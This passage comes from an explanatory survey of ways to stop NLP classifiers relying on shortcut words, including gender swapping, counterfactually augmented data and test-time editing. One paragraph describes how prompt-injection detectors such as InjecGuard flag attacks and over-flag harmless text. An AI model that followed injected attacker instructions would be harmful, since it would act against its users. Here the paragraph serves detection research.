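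Swapping requires a replacement word that fits the same contexts as the original. The same review warns that blind swapping turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man with hot flashes because of menopause. It adds that including swapped copies slows training.

Adding texts is the natural choice when a word has no good counterpart to swap in and the classifier needs the word to classify texts correctly. Suppose most comments mentioning "Muslim" in a collection are abusive. Deleting the word would hide whom a comment is about, which can affect whether it is toxic. Adding harmless comments about Muslims keeps the word but weakens its link to abuse.

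Prompt-injection detectors have a similar problem. They look for text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions, but they can also flag harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) calls this over-defense and tests for it with harmless texts that contain such words. To produce these texts, it compares word frequencies in known attacks and ordinary inputs to find candidate words, removes those picked out by mistake, and has language models write harmless texts around the rest. A developer could produce training texts the same way, but would then need different texts for the test.

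### Swapping gender words

Much of the early evidence on swapping comes from attempts to stop language systems from associating occupations with one gender. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced the name *counterfactual data augmentation* for adding swapped copies. If D is a set of texts x with correct answers y, and c is a function that swaps the listed words, the new training set is

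D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

Both versions have the same answer y, whereas in counterfactually augmented data (CAD), a method with a confusingly similar name, the rewrite has a different label.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, in which a program groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", the program should group "the doctor" with the pronoun, whether it is "he" or "she". The program scores how likely each pair of expressions is to belong together. Lu and colleagues measured bias for an occupation as the average difference between its score with "he" and its score with "she" over a set of template sentences. They averaged the absolute values over the occupations so that a preference for male engineers could not cancel a preference for female nurses.

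Their list contained pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". To keep the text sensible, they did not swap a word that referred to someone with a proper name, since "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". They also used grammatical tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

They trained two coreference systems on 2,408 documents, and a language model, which predicts the next word, on a small set of Wikipedia text. For the language model, they also tried the swap without the exceptions. They measured coreference performance by F1 score, where higher is better, and language model performance by perplexity, where lower is better. The bias scores for the two tasks are on different scales.

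| System | Bias before | Bias after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference system | 3.00 | 1.03 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Second coreference system | 2.95 | 0.93 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| Language model, with exceptions | 0.054 | 0.029 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| Language model, no exceptions | 0.054 | 0.008 | 83.4 | 83.6 |

Swapping removed about two thirds of the measured bias from the coreference systems with almost no drop in performance. Lu and colleagues also found that, without swapped copies, the bias grew during training as the loss fell, which is expected if the association helps to fit the data. Adding the copies prevented most of this growth. They compared swapping with an earlier method that removes the gender component from the list of numbers representing each word. When they applied that method to the second coreference system before training, it reduced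 bias by only 15%, because the system relearned the association from the unedited text.

The test is lenient, however, because it swaps "he" for "she" in the template sentences using the same list that produced the training copies. For this reason, Lu and colleagues expected the swap without exceptions to remove the measured bias completely. The results show that the systems react less to the listed words, but not whether they still pick up gender from other words.

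### First names and the words that nobody listed

The exception for proper names can strengthen the associations that swapping is meant to weaken. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text about Tom in which "he" is a successful and powerful executive. The exception leaves "he" unchanged because it refers to Tom, so the copy is identical to the original. With the copy added, the training set has "he" near "executive" twice as often and no additional "she".

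Their remedy is to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired male names with female ones, based on how common each name is and how strongly it goes with one gender. Pairing by frequency alone could match "Taylor", which both genders use, with "John", and a man called Taylor would become John and remain a man. If names were paired only by gender, the common "James" could be matched with the rare "Sybil", which would then occur mostly in contexts that used to mention James and become another sign of masculine text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues treated the two properties as coordinates and used a standard matching algorithm to find pairs of names that lie close together. They also used software that recognises names in context, so that "rose" and "mark" stay as they are when they are ordinary words.

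They also replaced copying with random substitution, swapping each document with probability one half. Copying makes nearly every word in a corpus occur an even number of times, which is unnatural. Random substitution avoids this and keeps the corpus at its original size, but balances the counts only approximately. In the 200 film reviews, the number of negative horror reviews would average 50 and typically differ from that by about five.

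To test the method, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word representations on news text and on Wikipedia. They measured whether words for mathematics were closer to male words, and words for the arts closer to female ones. On the news text this association disappeared, falling from 1.32 to −0.19 on a scale where zero means no difference. On Wikipedia it fell only from 1.64 to 1.05. A similar test measured whether career words were closer to male first names such as "John", and family words closer to female ones such as "Amy". On the news text that association fell only from 1.74 to 1.45, even though the method swaps such names.

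Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested words that were not on the list. "Football" and "business" are not gendered words, but they can become associated with each other because both often occur near masculine ones. The researchers took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the edit and checked whether they still formed a male and a female cluster afterwards. Cluster purity fell by 58% on the news text and by 39% on Wikipedia. The earlier swapping methods, which left names unchanged, did significantly worse.

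Yet when they trained a classifier on 1,000 such words to predict which gender a word had leaned towards, it was still right for 88.9% of another 4,000 on Wikipedia. These words are like "ghost" in the film reviews. Swapping thousands of names and gendered words had weakened the pattern among them, but it was still easy to find. Some of the pattern should remain, since "engineer" and "car" may be associated for reasons that have little to do with gender.

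Hall Maudslay and colleagues call the reliance on predefined word lists a fundamental limitation. Some entries can also do harm. The list from Lu and colleagues pairs "manager" with "manageress", which teaches a system that managers are men, even though "manager" has become neutral. The word "uterus" has no counterpart to swap in, and a list made only of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

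### Languages in which the rest of the sentence has to change

Swapping one word is often enough in English, but in Spanish the article and adjective have to agree with the noun. If an editor changes only the noun in "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer), the result is "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical. The correct version is "la ingeniera experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a procedure with four steps:

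1. A program parses the sentence and records each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, such as masculine and singular.
2. It changes the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. It works out which other tags have to change.
4. It generates the new form of each word from its dictionary form and its new tags.

The third step uses a probability model. Let m be the sequence of tags, T the tree of grammatical links between words, and p the parts of speech. Then

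Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φ_i(m_i) · ψ(m_i, m_j | p_i, p_j, ℓ),

where the product runs over every link of type ℓ between words i and j. The factor ψ is large if the tags of two linked words go together, and the program learns it from parsed sentences. The factor φ discourages needless changes. It equals a constant α greater than 1 if a word keeps its old tag, and 1 if the tag changes.

Suppose the noun is now feminine, α is 2.7, and ψ is 5 for an adjective that agrees with its noun and 0.1 for one that doesn't. Leaving the adjective masculine scores 2.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, while making it feminine scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the program changes it. The program leaves a Spanish verb such as "es" unchanged because it has no gender.

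On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the program produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun selected for change. In Spanish it missed about a quarter of the tags that should have changed, and in Hebrew more than a third. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change the gender of "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it can't detect that the two nouns refer to one person.

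Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without the converted copies. They measured stereotyping by comparing the log-probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". The table shows one example. A number closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

| Phrase | Original text | Noun swapped alone | Whole sentence converted |
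|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

Converting the whole sentence reduced the gap between the first two phrases from 3.7 to 2.0. Swapping only the noun left the gap about the same, and the model learned the grammatical error this introduced, making the ungrammatical phrase the most probable of the three. Across the four languages, full conversion reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

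These studies tested older systems. Researchers have since used swapping on newer systems and for other tasks, though in each case below people still chose which attribute to change. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes work in which further training on swapped text reduced gender bias in networks that, like BERT, represent a word differently in each context. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* reports that adding swapped copies greatly narrowed the difference between a hate speech classifier's error rates for men and women. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids the agreement problem by swapping words in the English source and using a translation system to produce the inflected sentence. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) goes beyond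 pairs of male and female words by adding sentences with singular "they".

### Shortcut words that carry meaning

All these edits rely on the correct label staying the same when the word changes, but changing "not" often changes the label. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the premise is that a differential adds up to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but follows from it once "not" is deleted.

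Joshi and colleagues estimated how often replacing a suspected shortcut feature changes the correct label. They hid the feature in 20 examples, had RoBERTa fill the gap with something else, and judged whether the correct label had changed. The probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a "!!" that they had planted at the end of hypotheses. The difference is large, though the sample is small. At a rate of 0.8, replacing the negation words in 100 such examples and keeping the labels would make about 80 labels wrong.

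Adding or removing whole examples until the feature is equally common with every label balances the data without creating wrong labels. But Joshi and colleagues found that balancing works differently for the two kinds of feature. They took examples from MNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occurred in the premise, balanced the labels, and trained RoBERTa on them. The classifier did badly on examples with little overlap, especially entailments, although overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. When they did the same with "!!", training on examples with the marks and testing on examples without them, accuracy hardly changed.

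This is because overlap changes what a classifier has to know. With high overlap, it may need to recognise that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same thing. With low overlap, it may need to know that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. A classifier can't learn the second skill from examples of the first, even if the label counts are equal. For words like "not", balancing helps mainly by giving the classifier more examples of rare combinations, such as double negatives.

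Removing such features from inside the network, instead of from the text, also fails. Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly finds and erases the direction in the network's representation that best reveals a feature. After about 300 rounds, overlap was largely gone, but accuracy on non-entailments with high overlap had dropped sharply. Erasing "!!" barely affected accuracy. Developers should therefore check what a word does before deleting or masking it. They should keep a word like "not" and add examples that use it with other labels.

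### Making the swap when the classifier is used

The methods so far change the training data, which is no help to someone using a language model that another company trained. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make the swap when the model classifies a text. An editor, usually another language model, writes one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, such as one for each genre. The classifier then scores every version, and the final answer is a weighted average:

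f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(τ(x, s)).

Here τ(x, s) is the text x edited to have shortcut value s, M is the classifier's predicted probability, and the weights w_s(x) add up to one. If the editor works perfectly and the weights don't depend on the genre of the original text, the answer doesn't depend on it either.

Equal weights are the simplest choice. Matton and colleagues assume that the genre and the rest of the text are independent once the label is fixed, and that the classifier has learned the training probabilities exactly. Each genre then multiplies the odds of "negative" by a fixed factor, which in the film reviews is 4 for horror and 1/4 for romance. Suppose the opinions in a review would by themselves justify an 80% probability of "negative", or odds of 4 to 1. The horror version gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and the romantic version even odds, or 50%. Their average, 72%, is too low,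 but the reviews are still ranked correctly because a review with harsher opinions always gets a higher average.

The best weight for each version is the probability of its genre given the rest of the text. In the training data, 80% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones are about horror films, so the horror version should get a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average is then 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50%, which is the correct 80%. A user without the training data can't calculate these probabilities by counting. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the classifier assigns to each edited text, which works only if the classifier has also learned how common such texts were in training. Their full method, Select-CTTA, uses unlabelled texts to check whether the shortcut is strong enough to matter, whether one version nearly always gets most of the weight, and whether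 the weights fit the classifier's predictions. If any check fails, the method goes back to equal weights.

They tested the method on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. The other task was to classify solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion of the solution. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, for models trained to predict both the texts and the labels.

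| Task | Link between shortcut and label | No edit | Select-CTTA | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | As in training | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.958 |
| Mathematics | Reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics | As in training | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.707 |

When the link was reversed, the unedited models did far worse than guessing, and the swap recovered most of the lost performance without any retraining. The swap made results worse when the link still held, because the shortcut gave useful information. Removing it is therefore worthwhile only if the user expects the link to change. Balanced training was clearly better in one case, where the models learned to predict only the labels. It scored 0.791 on the reversed mathematics test, compared with 0.676 for Select-CTTA.

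The method also helped language models without any special training. On the reversed mathematics test, the unedited models scored 0.113, meaning they mostly followed the user's opinion. Select-CTTA raised the score to 0.609, which is still poor for the task itself.

The edits in the mathematics task were exact, since the program only had to replace one sentence. The biographies were harder to edit. Claude Opus changed pronouns, titles, first names and names inside e-mail addresses, and Claude Sonnet checked the result. The paralegal test set contained only biographies for which the editor had managed to produce male, female and gender-neutral versions, so the scores don't cover biographies it couldn't rewrite in all three ways.

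An editor of this kind doesn't need a list of words. If told to change a review's genre from horror to romance, it might well replace "ghost" along with "horror", which a swap based on the original list would not do. But someone still has to tell it that genre is the shortcut and which genres to try. If the classifier also relies on the director's name, averaging its predictions across versions of the review won't remove that shortcut, because every version contains the same name.

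## Rewriting examples by hand so that the label changes

In the edits described so far, a developer first names a list of words or an attribute such as genre. Kaushik and colleagues named neither, and instead paid people to rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label became correct, letting them choose the words. The original texts and their rewrites together form *counterfactually augmented data* (CAD).

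### How people produced the rewrites

The editors worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each editor saw a review, its label and a target label, and had three instructions:

1. Make the target label correct.
2. Keep the text coherent.
3. Change nothing unnecessarily.

The third instruction is the one that weakens shortcuts, because it keeps words like "horror" in place when the label changes.

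Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews to keep the work manageable, then drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two people rewrote each review. The researchers read every rewrite over four weeks and rejected about 2%, because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, both rewrites were rejected. For each of the others, the researchers picked one acceptable rewrite at random. This left 1,707 pairs of originals and rewrites for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

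Natural language inference (NLI) needs more rewrites, because each label has two alternatives and an editor can change either text. Editors wrote two new hypotheses and two new premises for each original SNLI pair. Three other people then checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After the researchers discarded about 9% of the data, 6,664 revised pairs remained for training, four for each of 1,666 originals.

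They paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check, a total of $10,778. Revising a review took about five minutes in pilot tests, so editors earned roughly $7.80 an hour. The checks caught wrong labels and spam but apparently not needless changes, so avoiding those, as the third instruction required, depended on the editors' care.

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the reviews. Many editors replaced or inserted an adjective, turning a "highly fascinating" film into a "highly expected" one. Others added a remark, such as one doubting that anyone would watch past ten minutes, or put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. One editor changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", which leaves "fantastic" in a negative review. A program that swaps good words for bad ones would have replaced it.

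Some editors also changed the rating, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. This keeps the review coherent, but the rating then matches the verdict in both the original and the rewrite, so a classifier can still rely on it and ignore the rest of the review. Label flipping weakens a classifier's reliance only on features that the editors leave unchanged.

### Why "ghost" balances too

Suppose editors rewrite all 200 film reviews from the earlier example but leave the genre words and "ghost" in place. They replace "dull" in the 40 negative reviews that contain it. The 10 positive reviews that contain the word call their films "never dull", which the editors change to "always dull".

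| Word | Originals (neg. / pos.) | Rewrites (neg. / pos.) | Together (neg. / pos.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| "romantic" | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 100 / 100 |
| "ghost" | 48 / 12 | 12 / 48 | 60 / 60 |
| "dull" | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 50 / 10 |

Once the rewritten reviews are added, neither "horror" nor "ghost" predicts the label, although nobody named either word as a shortcut. Swapping the genre words had left "ghost" in 96 negative and 24 positive reviews. The z-statistic for "horror" falls from 6 to 0, while the one for "dull" rises from 4.2 to 5.2. Word counts from the enlarged collection can therefore separate "horror" from a genuine word of complaint that had the same frequencies in the original reviews.

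The result also applies to features other than single words. An original and its rewrite share all the text that the editor did not change. Any rule that uses only this shared text gives both the same label, and since their true labels differ, it labels exactly one of them correctly. Its accuracy over the whole collection is therefore 50%, whether it uses a name, a pair of words, the topic or a feature nobody has identified.

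Label flipping needs no list of shortcut words because most readers can tell what makes a review favourable or unfavourable, even though they can't tell from that review alone which links between words and labels will fail elsewhere. It takes more labour than using a word list, because someone has to rewrite each text separately, whereas a program can apply a finished list to a million reviews.

Small lapses do little harm. If editors needlessly drop "horror" when rewriting four of the 80 negative reviews, the word still appears in 100 negative and 96 positive texts. But rewriting only a small part of a large collection leaves most of the imbalance. If editors rewrote 9% of the 200 reviews, about three quarters of the texts containing "horror" would still be negative.

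### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on the reviews and tested each on original and rewritten reviews not used in training. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a linear support vector machine (SVM), which assigns each word a weight and adds up the weights.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, rewrites | BERT, originals | BERT, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
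| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewrites. Doubling the number of originals raised its score there only to 54.3%, while training on both originals and rewrites raised it to 87.3%. On ordinary reviews, however, models trained on CAD scored lower than those trained on the same number of originals, by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT (bottom two rows).

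BERT had much less room to improve, which fits the earlier evidence that pretrained classifiers depend less on irrelevant words. The same pool of editors wrote the training and test rewrites, so BERT's 95.1% accuracy may partly come from learning their habits.

When the SVM was trained on the originals alone, its most heavily weighted words included "will", "my" and "has" as signs of a positive review and "jesus", "your" and "effort" as signs of a negative one, along with the genre words. After training on both sets, none of these remained among them. Kaushik and colleagues explain that editors never changed such words because they had no bearing on the verdict. That can't fully explain "even", which is also on their list of words that lost their weight. By their own count, it was among the words editors most often removed when making a review positive, and also among those they most often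 inserted.

They also added the 1,707 rewrites to 19,000 original reviews. The SVM's accuracy on rewrites rose from 60.9% to 76.2% and BERT's from 88.3% to 93.9%, and neither lost accuracy on the originals. Naive Bayes stayed near chance on the rewrites, at 48.4%, probably because it works from word counts and the originals outnumbered the rewrites by 11 to 1. It had scored 91.2% when trained on equal numbers of originals and rewrites.

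### Results on other kinds of text

An out-of-distribution test avoids the problem of the editors' habits because it uses text they didn't edit. A review of a kitchen appliance has no film genre, but "excellent" and "awful" mean the same there as in a film review. Kaushik and colleagues tested classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, comparing those trained on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) with those trained on the same number of original film reviews. The classifiers trained on CAD did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was an LSTM with pretrained word representations, which scored 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained on CAD and 79.1% when trained on original reviews.

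These test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier could score higher by favouring the more common label. A follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each.

| Classifier and test | Unequal labels: originals | Unequal labels: CAD | Equal labels: originals | Equal labels: CAD |
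|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Amazon | 74.7% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 79.3% |
| SVM, Twitter | 61.2% | 66.5% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| SVM, Yelp | 81.8% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| BERT, Amazon | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| BERT, Twitter | 79.3% | 82.9% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
| BERT, Yelp | 85.3% | 89.4% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

The advantage remained, but its size depended a good deal on the test. Naive Bayes gained almost 16 points on Amazon with unequal labels but just over 4 with equal ones. With equal labels, BERT's gain shrank on Amazon and Yelp and grew on Twitter.

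Later tests on stronger classifiers are less favourable. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the same human rewrites to train RoBERTa-large. Compared with training on the originals, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 88.7% on the film sentences of SST-2 and from 73.0% to 80.7% on tweets, but fell from 94.9% to 92.2% on Yelp and from 95.2% to 94.3% on food reviews. EDA, a simple method that replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps words more or less at random and keeps the label, beat the human rewrites on all four tests. Some of the benefit of CAD may therefore come from variety in the training texts, which random edits also provide. In *CREST* (2023), however, adding human rewrites improved the classifier on every out-of-domain test.

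The rewrites made a much bigger difference in another task from Bae and colleagues, detecting sexist statements, for which people had rewritten such statements to make them no longer sexist. RoBERTa-large classified only 49.2% of the rewritten statements correctly after ordinary training and 37.7% after EDA, but 91.8% after training on the human rewrites. On statements from a separate source, accuracy rose modestly, from 81.0% to 83.1%.

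### Results on sentence pairs

The NLI rewrites also address a classifier's shortcut of judging the hypothesis without regard to the premise. The table shows the five pairs that one original could produce. The first three are slightly shortened from Kaushik and colleagues, and the last two are made up to complete the set.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
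| An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows. | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows. | The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |
| An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows. | The man has no glasses. | Entailment |
| An older man raises his eyebrows. | The man has no glasses. | Neutral |

"The man has no glasses" appears once with each label, so the word "no" in that sentence doesn't help predict the label, and a classifier has to use the premise.

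BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs but only 44.6% on pairs with a rewritten premise. When it was trained on the same number of pairs, but with originals and rewrites mixed, it scored 73.5% on the originals and 64.6% on the rewritten premises. Training on 500,000 original pairs, about 60 times as many, raised its score on the originals to 90.4%, but its score on the rewritten premises only to 54.3%. On pairs with a rewritten hypothesis, however, it scored higher with the 500,000 originals (74.3%) than with the mixture (69.6%).

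The hypothesis-only LSTM mentioned earlier scored 69% on original test pairs. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the mixture instead, it scored 44%. The rewrites account for only part of this drop, because the training set also shrank from 500,000 pairs to 8,300. An LSTM trained on 8,300 original hypotheses scored 60.2%, so about 9 of the 25 points come from the smaller training set and 16 from the rewrites.

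The LSTM trained on 500,000 hypotheses scored 15.4% on the pairs with rewritten premises, far below guessing. Each hypothesis appears in two of those pairs, once with each of the two labels it did not have originally. When the LSTM gives a hypothesis its original label, which it does 69% of the time, it is wrong on both pairs. In the other 31% of cases it is right on one of the two, so its accuracy should be half of 31%, or 15.5%.

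After training on the mixture, accuracy was still 44%, above the 34.7% from always choosing the most common label. The original hypotheses are perfectly balanced across labels in the mixture, so the remaining signal probably comes from the rewritten ones, each of which appears with a single label. Editors who wrote contradictions often inserted "no", as the writers of SNLI had. Better scores on rewritten pairs may not carry over to other data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data.

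### Editors who change different words

If a fixed set of words decided a review's label, two careful editors would change the same words. Kaushik and colleagues could check this because two people had rewritten each review. They divided the number of positions both editors had changed by the number at least one had changed. For example, if one editor changed words 1 to 4 and the other changed words 3 to 6, they would share two positions out of six, or 33%.

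Agreement between two editors averaged 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, but only 16.2% for those of more than 300. If two editors make the same number of changes, 25.5% agreement means that about 41% of each editor's changes match the other's.

Low agreement shows that the changed words are one editor's choice among several, not that the editors were careless. To make a favourable review negative, one editor may insert a sarcastic aside where another replaces three adjectives. The measure is strict, because it treats a remark inserted one sentence later as a different edit. In a long review with a dozen opinions, an editor can also reverse the overall verdict but leave some of the opinions unchanged, so the classifier sees genuine words of praise or complaint with both labels.

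### Telling a rewrite from an original

The 50% limit on rules that use the unedited text holds only if a classifier can't tell which reviews are rewrites. If it can, it could learn that horror reviews are negative among the originals and positive among the rewrites. In use it would get only ordinary reviews, so it would go back to labeling horror reviews negative.

Kaushik and colleagues raised this worry themselves and trained classifiers to tell original reviews from rewritten ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, while the SVM reached 67.4%, Naive Bayes 69.2% and BERT 77.3%. Asides like "(who are they kidding?)" and sudden quotation marks may well help classifiers identify rewrites. On the sentence pairs, BERT scored 64.8% for premises and 69.7% for hypotheses. Two out of three were rewrites, so always answering "rewrite" would give 66.7%, which means BERT learned almost nothing about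 how to tell them apart.

The worry is reasonable for the film reviews. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 77.3% of the 400 reviews as originals or rewrites, with its mistakes spread evenly. It then applies the genre rule to the reviews it classifies as originals and the reverse rule to those it classifies as rewrites. It will label 80% of the reviews correctly where it has identified the source correctly and 20% where it hasn't, or 66% overall. That is well below the 80% that the genre rule achieved on the original reviews, but above the 50% that a shortcut should achieve in this collection.

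An SVM has only one weight per word and can't make it depend on whether a text is an original or a rewrite, so the vanished weights of "horror" and "romantic" don't show whether BERT, which can, learned separate rules for each. BERT's performance on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp is better evidence that it didn't. Nobody had edited those texts, so a BERT with two sets of rules should have treated them like originals and gained little from the rewrites.

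### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

In the follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues asked why CAD should help at all, and began with a small linear model. A hidden factor z, such as the kind of film, influences both the expressed opinion x₁ and the genre words x₂, but only the opinion determines the label y:

x₁ = b·z + u₁, x₂ = c·z + u₂, y = a·x₁ + u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent random variation. A least-squares predictor that observes x₁ exactly gives it the weight a and gives x₂ no weight. The genre carries no information about the label beyond what the opinion already provides.

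The result changes if the predictor receives x₁ only with noise added. Suppose a, b and c are 1, z and the random terms each have variance 1, and the added noise has variance s. The weights are then 3/(3 + 2s) for the opinion and s/(3 + 2s) for the genre. In the last row of the table, the genre has added noise as well.

| Noise on opinion | Noise on genre | Weight of opinion | Weight of genre |
|---|---|---|---|
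| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The predictor uses the genre, x₂, to compensate for noise in the opinion, x₁. A review's text isn't noisy in this sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents opinions imperfectly, which has a similar effect. After label flipping, every genre value occurs with both a favourable and an unfavourable opinion, so x₂ is unrelated to y and gets no weight however noisy x₁ is.

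They also consider the reverse case, in which the reviewer's verdict causes the words. Genre then gets some weight even without noise, but rewriting a review to flip its label still breaks the link between genre and verdict. They call the analysis speculative because real text doesn't divide neatly into x₁ and x₂.

Under the model, if the edited words act like x₁, replacing them with random words should make a classifier rely more on shortcuts and hurt it most on unfamiliar data. Noise in the unedited words should do less harm there and might even help. To test this, they replaced between 10% and 100% of either group of words in the 1,707 original training reviews and repeated each run five times. The table compares no noise with full replacement.

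| Classifier and test | No noise | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Without the edited words, it still classified about three quarters of the IMDb reviews correctly but did no better than chance on Yelp. Its accuracy on the rewritten reviews fell to 17.1%, so it was relying almost entirely on the text that an original and its rewrite share. Without the unedited words, it lost about 10 points on IMDb and improved slightly on the other sites. The absolute scores are less certain than the changes, because the paper elsewhere gives 80.0% for an SVM trained on the same number of original reviews.

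BERT only partly fits the prediction. Noise in the edited words hurt its accuracy more, but replacing all the unedited words with noise still lowered it by 13.6 points on Yelp. Replacing only 10% of them raised its Yelp accuracy to 85.4%. Unedited words make up most of a review, so replacing them all leaves a few opinions surrounded by noise, which may be especially difficult for a network trained on connected text.

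Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test on SNLI, using words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. They kept only pairs with at least ten such words, and BERT had to choose between entailment and contradiction. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% with noise in the highlighted words, and to 70.8% with noise in the others. But many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words, so noise in the highlighted words destroyed more text. On pairs with similar numbers of both, the difference was smaller, with accuracy falling from 74.1% to 54.6% with noise in the highlighted words and to 61.9% with noise in the others.

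The words that a network weights heavily are evidently a poor substitute for the ones that a person would change. When words were selected by an LSTM's attention rather than by the editors, BERT still scored 85.4% on Yelp with 90% of them replaced, slightly more than without noise. Replacing 90% of the remaining words lowered the score to 63.2%.

The follow-up also tested whether people had to write the new reviews, using four programs designed to reverse a text's sentiment. On the three outside sites, an SVM trained on originals plus the programs' output never did better than one trained on the same total number of originals. BERT sometimes did better with the added output, and on Yelp it scored 84.7% with the best of the four programs, 84.3% with originals alone and 86.6% with CAD. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on rewrites from a newer program gave better results than training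 on human ones on most out-of-domain tests.

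## When the rewrites change only some of what decides the label

Label flipping stops "ghost" from predicting the verdict because editors leave the word in place. For the same reason, any genuine evidence they leave unchanged also stops predicting the verdict.

Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number words stay the same while the labels flip, so a naive Bayes classifier trained on such pairs gives number words no weight. It will miss the contradiction in "three children", which a classifier trained on ordinary pairs might have caught.

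### Complete and partial edits in a linear model

Joshi and He analyse this in the linear model described earlier, where the label y is +1 or −1, the robust features are centred on y·μ_r and the spurious ones on y·μ_s. They represent a rewrite as a shift of the features. The shift that makes the opposite label most likely moves the robust features by −2μ_r for a positive example and +2μ_r for a negative one, and leaves the spurious features unchanged.

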